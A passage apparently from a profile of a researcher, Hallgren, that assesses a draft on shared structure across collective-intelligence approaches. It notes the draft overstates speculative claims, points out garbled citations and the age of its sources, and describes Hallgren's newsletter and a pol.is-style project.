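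The other two conjectures are that systematic rules may connect individual behaviour with group behaviour, and that hard computing problems in the different fields may share enough structure for researchers to transfer algorithms between the fields. Hallgren suggests testing the conjectures on specific problems and inviting others to refute them, but reports no such tests.

Hallgren calls these correspondences "primarily speculative" but writes in the conclusion that the analysis has shown the four approaches to share one underlying structure. The *CI Lab* draft, dated the same day, also treats the common framework as already demonstrated. "Speculative" is the accurate description. The citations also need checking, since one lists the authors as Raphael Koster, "Daniel Application" and "Computer Science from Degrees". The newest work in the bibliography dates from February 2025, so Hallgren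 may have written much of the draft a year before the date on its first page.

The website advertises a newer series of research notes, "Collective Wizardry Weekly", on mathematics, simulations and the design of decision-making systems, but does not date or list individual issues. In another undated EA Forum comment, Hallgren described their current focus as open-source "bridging and recommendation algorithms like pol.is but for science". Pol.is is an online tool that collects short statements, groups participants by how they vote on them, and highlights statements that opposing groups both support. Hallgren did not name any collaborators or say whether the project belonged to Equilibria Network.
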